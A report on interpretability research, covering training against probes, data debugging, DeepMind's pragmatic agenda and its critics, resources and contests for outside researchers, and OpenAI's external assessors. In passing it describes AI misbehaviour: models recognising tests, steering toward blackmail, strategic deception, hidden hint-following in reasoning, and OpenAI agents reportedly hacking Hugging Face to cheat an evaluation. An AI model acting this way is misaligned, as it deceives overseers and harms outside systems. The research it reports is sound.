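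The new probes mainly classified labelled examples from a dataset. They show that the trained models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but an auditor needs to know whether a probe would reveal a fault that the model conceals. A closer test would be to plant a known fault in a model, train against a probe for it, and ask auditors with other tools to find what remained of it. Nobody knows, for example, whether training against a probe also weakens activation oracles, which Nanda lists as a question to study. The 2026 experiment also leaves open what would happen under much stronger training pressure.

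The trained models also had a practical fault. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers were broken text. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model treated "bomb" as slang for delicious and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe had penalised harmful content without specifying what a good answer looks like. In the honesty training, by contrast, answers stayed coherent.

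### Better training data

Developers can often fix a fault by finding and changing the training examples that cause it, without putting a detector into training. In June 2026 Goodfire published predictive data debugging, a method that forecasts what a model will learn from a dataset before the full training run. In *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior*, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the open Olmo models, describes how Goodfire applied the method.

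Olmo's preference data pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Training on it improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual examples in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged an answer. It could then test targeted changes to the data and check whether Olmo kept its improved general abilities. The method also showed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to look for.

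This work was possible because Ai2 publishes the preference data, the training recipes and intermediate versions of the model. It also avoids the main objection, because training never rewards the model for silencing a detector. The problem could return in a weaker form if a developer kept changing the data until a particular detector found nothing and then cited that detector as evidence of safety.

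DeepMind's team calls better data an extremely strong baseline for any method that uses internals in training. Several results from 2026 support that view:

- **Stopping early:** *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that, on average, models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before emergent misalignment appeared. The worst case was 75%.
- **Adding good examples:** In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data reduced misalignment more than steering did.
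- **Filtering:** *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts misalignment from the training data and removes the examples responsible. On one real dataset, this worked better than a simpler classifier for three of four models and equally well for the fourth.
- **Correcting examples:** *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a study of Olmo 2 in which researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the most harmful pairs. This reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs did, but only at the largest of the three scales tested.

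On Mistral 7B, the probe-trained models balanced safety and ability better than models trained directly on preferred and rejected responses, until the number of training pairs reached 5,000. A company with few examples of a fault might therefore gain more from training with a probe than from training directly on those examples.

DeepMind's team sees the best opportunity in faults that better data is unlikely to fix, such as a model that behaves well in training but not in real use. Such a model's training transcripts would look fine, so a developer would have no bad examples to correct. A signal from inside the model might distinguish genuine good behaviour from pretence, but a developer who trained on that signal would need a different detector to check that the training had worked.

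## Who or what should set the research agenda?

Whether anyone builds that second detector depends on how researchers choose their projects. People often confuse three motives for choosing one: curiosity about how networks work, a safety goal, and a customer's needs.

Work on hallucinations shows how research agendas can differ. Two researchers working with Google DeepMind's interpretability team came across SAE features that were active when a model knew facts about the person or thing being discussed. Steering with these features made the model invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues value this result more as evidence that SAEs can turn up things nobody was looking for than for what it reveals about hallucinations. Goodfire's work on hallucinations aimed instead to make a model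 state fewer falsehoods at a low cost.

| Motive | Question about hallucinations | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How does a model represent whether it knows something? | An explanation that survives attempts to refute it |
| Safety goal | Would the same method reveal what a more dangerous model knows? | Good results on a task that stands in for the future one |
| Customer | Can the model make fewer false statements? | Fewer errors on the customer's data, at a price worth paying |

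A single project can serve curiosity, safety and product goals, and the motive matters most when the project stalls. A curious researcher may stay with a question for years. A safety team has reason to drop it once the answer no longer matters for safety, and a company has reason to drop it once a cheaper fix appears.

DeepMind turned to pragmatic interpretability for safety reasons, since Nanda and colleagues put preparing for AGI first. They distinguish their work from applied interpretability, where the goal itself is a present-day task such as monitoring for misuse. DeepMind's separate applied team also says it chooses projects for their effect on safety rather than for commercial reasons.

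### DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Neel Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead. His team's post gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still lose part of each activation, and the error shows no sign of going away. Networks compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly rely on long reasoning and on tools, so there is more to explain.

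The team's work on SAEs persuaded it to measure progress differently. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they could reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew what a smaller error implied about what SAEs could do. The team learned far more when it tested them on a task, such as detecting harmful intent, and found that ordinary probes did better.

It now recommends that researchers start from a safety outcome, pick an intermediate goal (a "North Star"), and then find a proxy task they can measure on today's models. Casademunt and a colleague, for example, wanted better control over fine-tuning. Their intermediate goal was to control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from the data. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several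 methods failed before they arrived at concept ablation.

Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the intermediate goal. But even a good task can mislead, since a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests, which researchers can check.

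The team also allows exploration without a chosen task, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers should then turn their findings into a falsifiable prediction about more than interpretability concepts. For example, a steering vector that makes a model commit blackmail more often is stronger evidence than an SAE feature whose label mentions testing. A project without such a result can have one extension.

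Nanda and colleagues want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. They also believe that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, so frequent tests would help even if AGI were 20 years away.

### Do breakthroughs come from plans?

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. He imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

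A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that one research direction in ten is fruitful, and a team has a year. With two-week limits it can try 26 directions, of which 2.6 are fruitful on average. With six months for each, it can try two, of which 0.2 are fruitful. If a fruitful direction shows promise within two weeks with probability *p*, and always does so within six months, the short limit finds more when

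2.6*p* > 0.2, or *p* > 0.077.

A team with short limits therefore finds more fruitful directions even if only one in 12 of them shows early promise. But if only one in 100 of the greatest breakthroughs shows promise within two weeks, the slower team would find nearly eight times as many of them. The model leaves out the time needed to follow up a promising start, and nobody knows the true value of *p* for breakthroughs.

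Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and they report disagreement within the team about how much of it to do. They describe the two-week limit as a check-in, after which researchers can continue if they still have ideas or try a new approach to the same hard problem. Slower work, such as developing new architectures, needs longer limits. They still favor steering additional researchers away from curiosity-driven science, mainly because they expect it to attract more people than its value justifies, since many researchers find it the most appealing.

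That reply depends on how many people do each kind of work, and Nanda and colleagues admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious research is overcrowded. The reply is also weaker than it was in December 2025, because Anthropic's team has since made a similar move and it is now harder to call pragmatic work neglected.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind challenged another part of Ngo's view. Ngo distinguished three kinds of safety research: science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence; engineering, which makes models safer without relying on fundamental principles; and work used mainly to persuade politicians or company leaders. He worried that pragmatic interpretability would start as engineering and gradually become persuasion. For instance, research on models that recognise when they are being tested could end up being used as evidence in a political argument instead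 of helping to fix the models.

Shah replied that most progress is incremental, and that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what people usually call science. He thinks that work such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo doubts that many such efforts reliably add up to less risk and wants methods that researchers would know in advance to be sound, and the two did not settle the disagreement.

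Another commenter objected to curiosity itself, because it had driven much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that AI researchers had originally tried to understand cognition but put that aim on hold when they turned to scaling up deep learning.

David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered DeepMind in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) with the story of Galileo's telescope. In his account, Galileo ground the telescope's lenses from the fine glass that artisans in Murano, near Venice, were making for spectacles around 1600. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show distant ships. He then pointed it at the night sky, which had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

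A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time, so his curiosity was not idle. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to DeepMind's position, since Nanda and colleagues also advise people to explore areas where discoveries are likely to matter. Bau, however, would ask what thinking, belief and meaning are even if the answers had no practical use.

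Bau says interpretability research can also aim to expand what people understand in a world full of capable AI, a purpose that fits none of the three motives neatly. He considers this the most important kind of interpretability research and thinks the field does too little of it.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. One of its arguments compares full understanding to a debugger. A programmer can print a few values from a faulty program as it runs and guess the rest, but a debugger shows much more and can expose several false assumptions at once. Full understanding could similarly help researchers tell apart two explanations that both fit a model's behaviour, such as scheming and confusion.

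The OpenAI researcher also argues that such knowledge is more likely to apply to future models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. Knowing why helps them predict which changes would break it.

DeepMind's complaint about missing feedback applies only partly to this programme, because ambitious work has its own measurements. Researchers can replace activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them over time. Goodfire's neuron descriptions have since done fairly well on a weaker version, though only for single neurons and strong activations.

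Circuits have also become much smaller. The 2022 circuit for completing a name in GPT-2 contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's weight-sparse models can perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But OpenAI trained those models to be simple, so the difference comes from the networks as well as the methods. The researcher next hopes for an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from which the field could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

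One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible. A model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and a perfect answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give better-supported answers than other methods do, but still wanted the work to continue, partly because it may apply to very different systems.

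The dispute over training on interpretability provides another reason for ambitious work. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then train the model to reduce it, which can teach the model to hide the signal. A second commenter argued that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead. This commenter would judge a research programme by what it could achieve in ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. That standard favours ambitious work more as AI agents improve, because they can describe far more neurons than people can.

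Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, like any other approach, but don't ask for it to stop. They would welcome a complicated method that succeeded where simple ones had failed.

The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticizes this standard. Its author argues that interpretability methods must compete with methods that need fewer resources because they look only at outputs. The research that survives has beaten the baseline but may not have explained anything. On this view, researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving a measured outcome.

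DeepMind's team has a partial answer. It expects new methods to beat baselines, but new explanations have to yield a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be right. However, the team also thinks most research on today's models matters for what it teaches about methods, so it will usually apply the stricter test of beating baselines.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes an approach between these positions. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries probes, steering and anything else that might help until they understand it. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not as a guide during the research, and is wary of focusing too much on one.

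One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to represent the model's character as an assistant. They could then test whether fixing activations at a high value along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before anyone noticed the direction.

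The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also started with curiosity about what would happen if researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Searching for the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would have spoiled the result, because the search might have found one that simply made the model worse. The researchers could safely optimise only for suppressing the model's recognition of the test. Even that did not identify a single best vector, since several stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, and the researchers had to explore further to understand why.

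Nanda and colleagues credit this success to unusual access and good judgement about which leads to follow. Lindsey's team is among the first to look inside each new Claude model and can read transcripts from its training, so its explorations are likely to find something. Nanda and colleagues doubt that many other researchers can relax the time limits as safely. Free exploration is also compatible with near-term goals, as Lindsey's priorities for late 2026 show.

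### Six orientations

Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability are two of six research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish. A model that flatters its users could lead to a different question under each:

| Orientation | Aim | A possible question about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve proxy tasks related to safety | What is the simplest change that reduces it? |
| Ambitious | Understand the mechanism completely | Which steps turn a user's message into praise? |
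| Developmental | Describe how models learn | When in training did the tendency appear? |
| Across time | Understand the causes of behaviour | What led to this particular answer? |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Can the model report correctly why it praised the user? |
| Automated | Discover more by automating the work | Can agents find the mechanism without help? |

Research with the same orientation can have different motives. A scientist might study how flattery develops in a model because they are interested in how learning works, while a company might study it to find out when to stop fine-tuning.

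A single rule for choosing and dropping projects would work badly for the six. An agent may run a standard experiment in an afternoon, but a developmental study may need snapshots from an entire training run. Introspective work requires a separate check on whether a model's reports about itself are true, and automated work requires people to decide how much to trust the agents. Barez and colleagues also count opportunity costs among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, since people and money spent on one approach to safety can't be used for another.

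### What customers add

Dario Amodei has argued that interpretability could give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, may have to give the applicant a reason. If one developer could supply reliable reasons, it could win the bank's business, and its competitors would need to invest in interpretability too. The prospect of profit could then lead developers to fund research that they would not fund for safety alone.

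This works only if customers can tell a true explanation from one that is merely plausible. Until someone checks, a seller can earn the same from either, and plausible explanations are easy to produce. The incentive to find true explanations is therefore strongest where a regulator or court tests the reasons companies give.

Customers also test methods on real data, where a method can fail even if it did well in a paper. Nanda and colleagues call applied projects "a source of rich feedback" about the practical side of interpretability. The probe for Reflection AI's model, for instance, did much worse on sessions from real use than on artificial ones, a gap researchers would have missed if they had tested only on artificial data. But customers will complain about false alarms and can't report failures they don't notice, such as a model successfully deceiving them.

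Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* sets the goal of moving from powerful but unreliable AI to intentionally designed systems, ideally before superintelligent models are in wide use. That goes far beyond any one customer's problem, and a client that needs a better detector for personal data pays for only a small part of it. The plan depends on client work also advancing the science, or on investors funding the rest.

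Short horizons are a risk when customers set the research agenda, because a customer wants a working product by the end of a contract. A five-year study of whether networks have unique explanations would have few buyers, however often the researchers checked their progress. DeepMind's researchers check every two weeks whether they are still on course, but their goal may be years away.

Companies may also keep results secret. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They have similar control over research on their private models. A company might withhold a method because it gives an advantage, or a failure because it is embarrassing, and this selective publication would distort what everyone else believes. If ten companies test a method and it works for three, but only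 those three and one of the others publish their results, the published success rate is 75% instead of 30%. DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs despite this incentive.

Researchers who study commercial models depend on the developers for access. This lets a developer influence which incidents, training data and model versions they examine, even if it never changes their conclusions. Employees usually see more than outsiders, but their employer has a say in what they publish.

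### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Goodfire's position in 2026 shows how these interests can overlap. Anthropic was an investor in Goodfire when OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, explored buying it for more than $5 billion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership after OpenAI's security breaches, and Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Cammarata is best known for basic research on neurons, so OpenAI seems to have wanted more than help with the breaches.

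News of the talks appeared on 16 November. On the same day, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors.

If OpenAI acquired Goodfire, Goodfire's researchers might get better access to the strongest models and more time for basic questions, because they would no longer need a customer for each project. But OpenAI would control what they published, and they could no longer assess OpenAI independently. Other developers might also lose Goodfire as a supplier of interpretability methods.

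Goodfire's independence is limited even without a sale. One of its investors competes with the company it assesses, and Goodfire has reason to think that company might one day buy it. A harsh assessment could put off the possible buyer, and a lenient one could spare the investor's competitor criticism that the facts justify. This does not show that Goodfire's findings are biased, but rules on conflicts of interest would need to cover possible deals as well as current payments.

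### Have products changed the questions?

Product needs have clearly led to some research problems. Common probe designs failed on the very long prompts that Gemini has to handle, so Google DeepMind's researchers developed designs that worked on them. Rakuten's needs led Goodfire to work on detectors that learn from synthetic data. These cases show that products can add questions to the research agenda, but not that anyone dropped other questions to make room.

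Broader changes of direction are harder to attribute. Nanda and colleagues deny that they turned to pragmatic work to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot of autonomy. They also point out that people outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same approach. This makes the safety motive more credible, because these people had no Google product to support. It doesn't rule out commercial influence, since an employer can benefit from a change that researchers make for other reasons.

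Amodei's hope for a commercial advantage and Goodfire's hope for intentionally designed AI are also statements of intent. They don't show which projects the companies approved or refused as a result.

Companies with products sometimes pay for basic research. OpenAI supported the work on weight-sparse models, which need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability and so have no obvious commercial use. Goodfire published its research on neurons while selling a platform. Anthropic's team spent years on the ambitious goal before it changed its priorities. The incidents that Lindsey cites among the reasons for the change involved commercial models, so safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. A company that finds out why its model attacked strangers' computers both reduces a danger and protects its business.

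Project records would be better evidence than stated motives. An investigator could classify the projects that a company team proposed, funded and rejected before and after it took on product work. University teams would be the comparison, because new models changed what everyone could study. Suppose monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the company team's projects, and from 10% to 30% of university projects. Only the extra 10 percentage points would suggest an effect of the product work, and better access to real traffic could explain part of that. The rejected proposals would be especially useful, because published papers leave out the questions that a company decided not to study.

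## How can outside researchers contribute?

Outside researchers can study many of the questions that companies leave aside without resources that only a company has. The equipment they need depends mostly on which model they study. Weights usually take up two bytes per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters needs about 1.2 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop. A model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, which usually means renting several GPUs. To study the activations of a leading commercial model, a researcher needs an agreement with its developer.

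| What the project needs | Examples of open questions |
|---|---|
| A laptop and a small open model | Does the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 respond to a plain V shape? When two circuits reproduce the same outputs, do they make different predictions about new inputs? |
| A large open model and rented GPUs | How much of the apparent cleanness of Goodfire's neurons comes from the router? Does training against a probe weaken activation oracles? |
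| The internals of a frontier model | Do newer Claude models attack less often because of better training or because they recognise tests? What share of the faults that arise in ordinary training do interpretability tools find? |

Small models can settle important questions, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The three teams that disagreed about how networks combine shuffles used networks with a single hidden layer, and they exposed weaknesses in tests that researchers also apply to large models. But a small model only helps if it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can't study evaluation awareness, for example, in a model that can't recognise a test. It makes sense to start with the smallest model that clearly shows the behaviour and to repeat any positive result on a larger model from another family.

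### One project from question to result

Suppose a researcher has one rented GPU and two weeks. Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models can follow a wrong hint without mentioning it. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the written reasoning, so they would benefit from knowing whether activations reveal the hint's influence when the text does not. The researcher could test this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model from Ai2. Its training data is public, so a later project could look for the examples that led it to follow hints.

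The researcher first needs chains of thought labeled as hint-driven or independent. The model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each without a hint and ten times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. The researcher keeps only the hinted chains that end in B and never mention the professor. A chain is hint-driven if the model never chose B without the hint, and independent if it chose B at least nine times out of ten without the hint, since it would probably have made that mistake anyway. The chains in both groups follow a hint and end in a wrong answer, so a probe can't separate the groups just by detecting either.

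Ten runs leave some doubt about the labels, because a model that picks B 25% of the time has about a 6% chance of never picking it in ten runs. The researcher therefore adds 40 runs without the hint for each of 200 questions set aside for the final test. That brings the total to 28,000 chains, or 84 million tokens if the average chain has 3,000. A GPU that generates 2,000 tokens a second, by working on many chains at once, needs about 12 hours, which costs about $35 at $3 an hour.

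Before training a probe, the researcher writes down a prediction that could fail:

*On new subjects and with a new kind of hint, a linear probe will catch at least 10 percentage points more of the hint-driven chains than the best language model that reads the same text, when each flags 5% of the independent chains.*

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind advise researchers to try simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only when these fail. That advice, together with the team's two-week limit, gives a timetable:

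| Days | Work | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Write the prediction, generate the chains and read 50 of them | The model rarely follows the hints |
| 4–5 | Prompt several language models to judge the chains | They already catch nearly every case |
| 6–8 | Train the probe and run the controls | The probe has learned something about the questions, not the hint |
| 9–10 | Steer the model along the probe's direction | A random direction has the same effect |
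| 11 | Run the final test once | |
| 12–14 | Write up the result and publish the data and code | |

The most important control tests whether the probe detects tempting questions instead of the influence of a hint. The probe might do this because the model finds B tempting on all the questions in the independent group and on none in the other. The researcher trains a second probe on activations from runs without any hint. If this probe separates the two groups equally well, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects the hint's influence.

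Steering can test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If subtracting the probe's direction makes the model follow hints less often, and subtracting random directions of the same length does not, the direction probably plays some part in the behaviour. If steering has no effect, the probe might still work as a detector.

The final test uses subjects and a type of hint that played no part in training, such as a note in a file's metadata. Suppose it includes 100 hint-driven chains, each from a different question. The probe catches 62 and the best language model catches 55. There are 22 chains that only the probe catches and 15 that only the language model catches, so

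difference = 22 − 15 = 7 percentage points

standard error ≈ √(22 + 15) ≈ 6 percentage points.

Two standard errors either way give a range of about −5 to 19 points. The result is inconclusive, because the probe may be worse than the language model or its advantage may be larger than predicted. If the probe had caught only 48, including 12 that the language model missed, and the language model had caught 19 that the probe missed, the range would be about −18 to 4 points. That would be a clear negative result, because it would rule out an advantage of 10 points.

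Negative and inconclusive results are both worth publishing. A company could learn from a negative result that a probe is unlikely to add much to a text monitor for this behaviour in this model. If the result is inconclusive, someone else could combine the data with a larger test. Writing the prediction down in advance also prevents the researcher from trying 20 layers and several kinds of probe on the final test and reporting only the best result.

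### What would make a lab use the result?

Even if the experiment clearly succeeded, the probe would need more work before a company could use it. A false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable in a first experiment but far too high for a large service. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 independent chains with no false alarms.

The company would also want to know whether the probe works on long conversations, other languages and a second family of models. It would compare the probe with its own best monitor, which is probably better than anything an outsider can build by prompting. If the researcher proposes steering as a fix, the company needs evidence that steering leaves the model's other abilities intact. Code that runs in a common serving engine saves the company's engineers work, and they can use a list of known failures to decide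 where to keep another check.

Results can also influence a lab without becoming a product. If a simple test reveals a flaw in a method that several teams use, those teams can stop relying on it. This work suits outsiders because it requires a careful experiment on a public model but no access to customers.

### Shared models and tools

Outside researchers rarely need to train their own SAEs. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets users browse the features in many such collections, see the texts that activate them and steer some models. Language models write most of its feature labels, so the labels are hypotheses to test.

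Circuit tracing also has public code, which came from the Anthropic Fellows programme. According to Anthropic, researchers can use it to trace circuits on supported models, view and annotate attribution graphs, and change feature values to see how the output responds. Changing feature values lets them check a graph against the model.

Researchers can practice finding hidden traits on models where the right answer is known, including the 56 fine-tuned models from *AuditBench* and the Taboo models that keep a secret word. They can also try the public activation oracles and natural language autoencoders on the models these tools support.

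Researchers studying how training shapes behaviour also need the training data, which Ai2 publishes for its Olmo models. EleutherAI's older Pythia models come with 154 snapshots from each training run, which researchers can use to find out when a circuit appears. But the Pythia models are too weak to show most of the behaviour that worries safety teams.

Large open models are harder to run at home. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University, runs some of them on shared hardware and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely.

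These resources save a lot of work, but they also draw researchers towards the same few models. If most circuit studies use Gemma because its transcoders are free, a quirk of Gemma could look like a general fact about language models. Repeating a known result on a model without ready-made tools is duller than another study of the same features, but probably more valuable.

### Fellowships and grants

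Fellowships offer money, computing power and an experienced supervisor. MATS, a research and education nonprofit, runs the best-known independent programme. According to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, it pairs fellows with mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and covers housing, meals and travel. More experienced researchers can apply for a longer residency, which has places for up to 30 people a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. *Announcing the MATS Residency* gives March 2027 as the next application window.

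More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full time. Applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier papers. Goodfire wanted more experienced fellows, with a strong machine learning background and the ability to carry out a project on their own, but it didn't require a background in interpretability. Its job advertisement says that Goodfire does not sponsor new visas for fellows.

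| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget | Place | Application dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | 12 weeks from 19 January | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote | Closed 6 September 2026 |
| MATS residency | 6 to 24 months | Not listed here | No preset limit | Berkeley, London or Washington | Next window March 2027 |
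| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week for the May and July 2026 cohorts | About $15,000 a month | Workspace in Berkeley or London | Rolling; 18 October 2026 for the January cohort |
| Goodfire fellowship, autumn 2025 | 3 months | Depends on experience | Necessary costs covered | San Francisco, in person | Closed 31 October 2025 |

A place in a company's research programme does not always bring access to the company's models. In the call for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic told applicants that they would mainly use outside resources, such as open models and public APIs (interfaces that let programs send text to a model and receive its answers). OpenAI's external fellowship provides a stipend, mentors and API credits, but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Someone who wants to study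 open models therefore loses little by choosing an independent programme. The main advantage of a company programme is working with people who know which questions the company needs answered.

Fellowships are competitive, but their public project lists are useful even to people who aren't accepted. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects from four programmes after mostly unsuccessful applications for AI safety positions. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth studying. An outsider can read the same lists for free, pick a question nobody has taken up, and include the finished result in their next application.

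Researchers who only need to query commercial models can apply for credits. *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes Anthropic's offer of free use of its standard models for safety and alignment work. OpenAI runs a similar programme and especially encourages early-stage researchers with little money or institutional support. These credits pay for baselines, such as having a commercial model judge chains of thought, but the API does not return activations. Independent researchers need other funding for living costs and GPUs. Charitable funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund have paid for individual AI safety projects.

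### Contests

Contests let people without a reputation compete on results, but the scoring rule determines what kind of work they do. Martian planned to judge entries for its $1 million prize by how much progress they made on the problems it had named, rather than by a single score. This leaves room for theory and unusual ideas, but entrants can't calculate in advance how well they will do. Martian planned to pay both grants for promising research and awards for finished work, and set a deadline of 1 February 2026. The prize focuses on models that write code, because researchers can run a program, inspect its intermediate steps and check whether it is correct.

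The Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which each entry is an algorithm that receives a network's weights and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The networks have random weights and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Entries must stay within a limit on computation, and the one with the smallest mean squared error wins.

The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. For a neuron in the first layer, there is a better way. The inputs follow a normal distribution, so the neuron's weighted sum z does too, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that comes directly from the weights. Its average output after ReLU is then

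E[max(z, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

The formula gives this value exactly and needs almost no computation, while averaging 100 random runs would typically miss it by about 15%, and averaging 10,000 runs by about 1.5%. The formula fails in later layers because their inputs depend on each other and no longer follow a normal distribution. ARC's own methods already beat random sampling in very wide networks but fail as the number of layers grows.

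Untrained networks are a long way from ARC's goal of answering questions such as whether an advanced AI would undermine human control in some rare situation. Sampling may never produce that situation, and the AI may recognise an artificial version of it. ARC hopes to solve the problem for random weights first and then adapt the solution to each step of training, but this may fail. The contest began with a warm-up round, and ARC promised at least $100,000 in total for later rounds. One prize is for the best score and another is for the algorithmic idea that ARC likes most. Entrants may use language models freely, partly because ARC wants to find out whether these models can make progress on its research.

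The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses real reasoning models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve unseen maths problems. For each problem, the organisers pair a model that passed all their robustness checks with one they caught relying on a misleading pattern, such as a detail in the wording that has nothing to do with the mathematics. Entrants must identify the robust model in each pair, and their score is the share of pairs they get right, so guessing scores 50%.

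High accuracy would be useful, but a method could achieve it without learning anything about the models' reasoning. If a few models are robust on most problems, the method could learn to recognise those models by their style. A fair test would include models that are robust on some problems and not on others. The label "robust" also covers only the patterns the organisers checked.

The organisers offered entrants up to 128 H200 GPUs through a one-page application, and more if the proposal justified them. They also provided ready-to-run copies of the maths models and reports on how the models were trained. A separate track for models below 10 billion parameters makes it practical to use SAEs and transcoders. The deadline for submissions was 25 October 2026, with two weeks in November set aside for checking the results and the workshop scheduled for 11 December.

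### Becoming a design partner

A design partner is an early customer that helps a company develop a product by using it on a real problem. The partner contributes the problem, some data or a model, and time from people who can recognize a correct answer. In return, it usually gets early access, help from the company's engineers and some influence over what they build next. Terms vary, and companies seldom publish them.

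Rakuten got a detector for personal data from its project with Goodfire, and Prima Mente got a possible biomarker to test. In return, Goodfire got customers who could tell whether the results were useful, which public benchmarks don't provide.

Hospitals and university laboratories that train their own scientific models are good partners for this kind of work. Before starting, they should agree with the company on who may publish, whether the company can reuse their data, who owns any probe or discovery, and which simple baseline the method has to beat. A partner that isn't allowed to publish negative results could end up helping to advertise a method that failed elsewhere.

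An independent researcher with no unusual model or data has less to offer, and may do better as an ordinary customer or with free tools. Goodfire's research agent costs $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. That could be good value for a funded group, but it is far more than the $35 spent on computing in the two-week project.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

A few outside organisations now have much closer access to frontier models, partly because of an incident in July 2026. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model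 used inside a company can also cause harm before release, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | Two reports, subject to requests for redactions |
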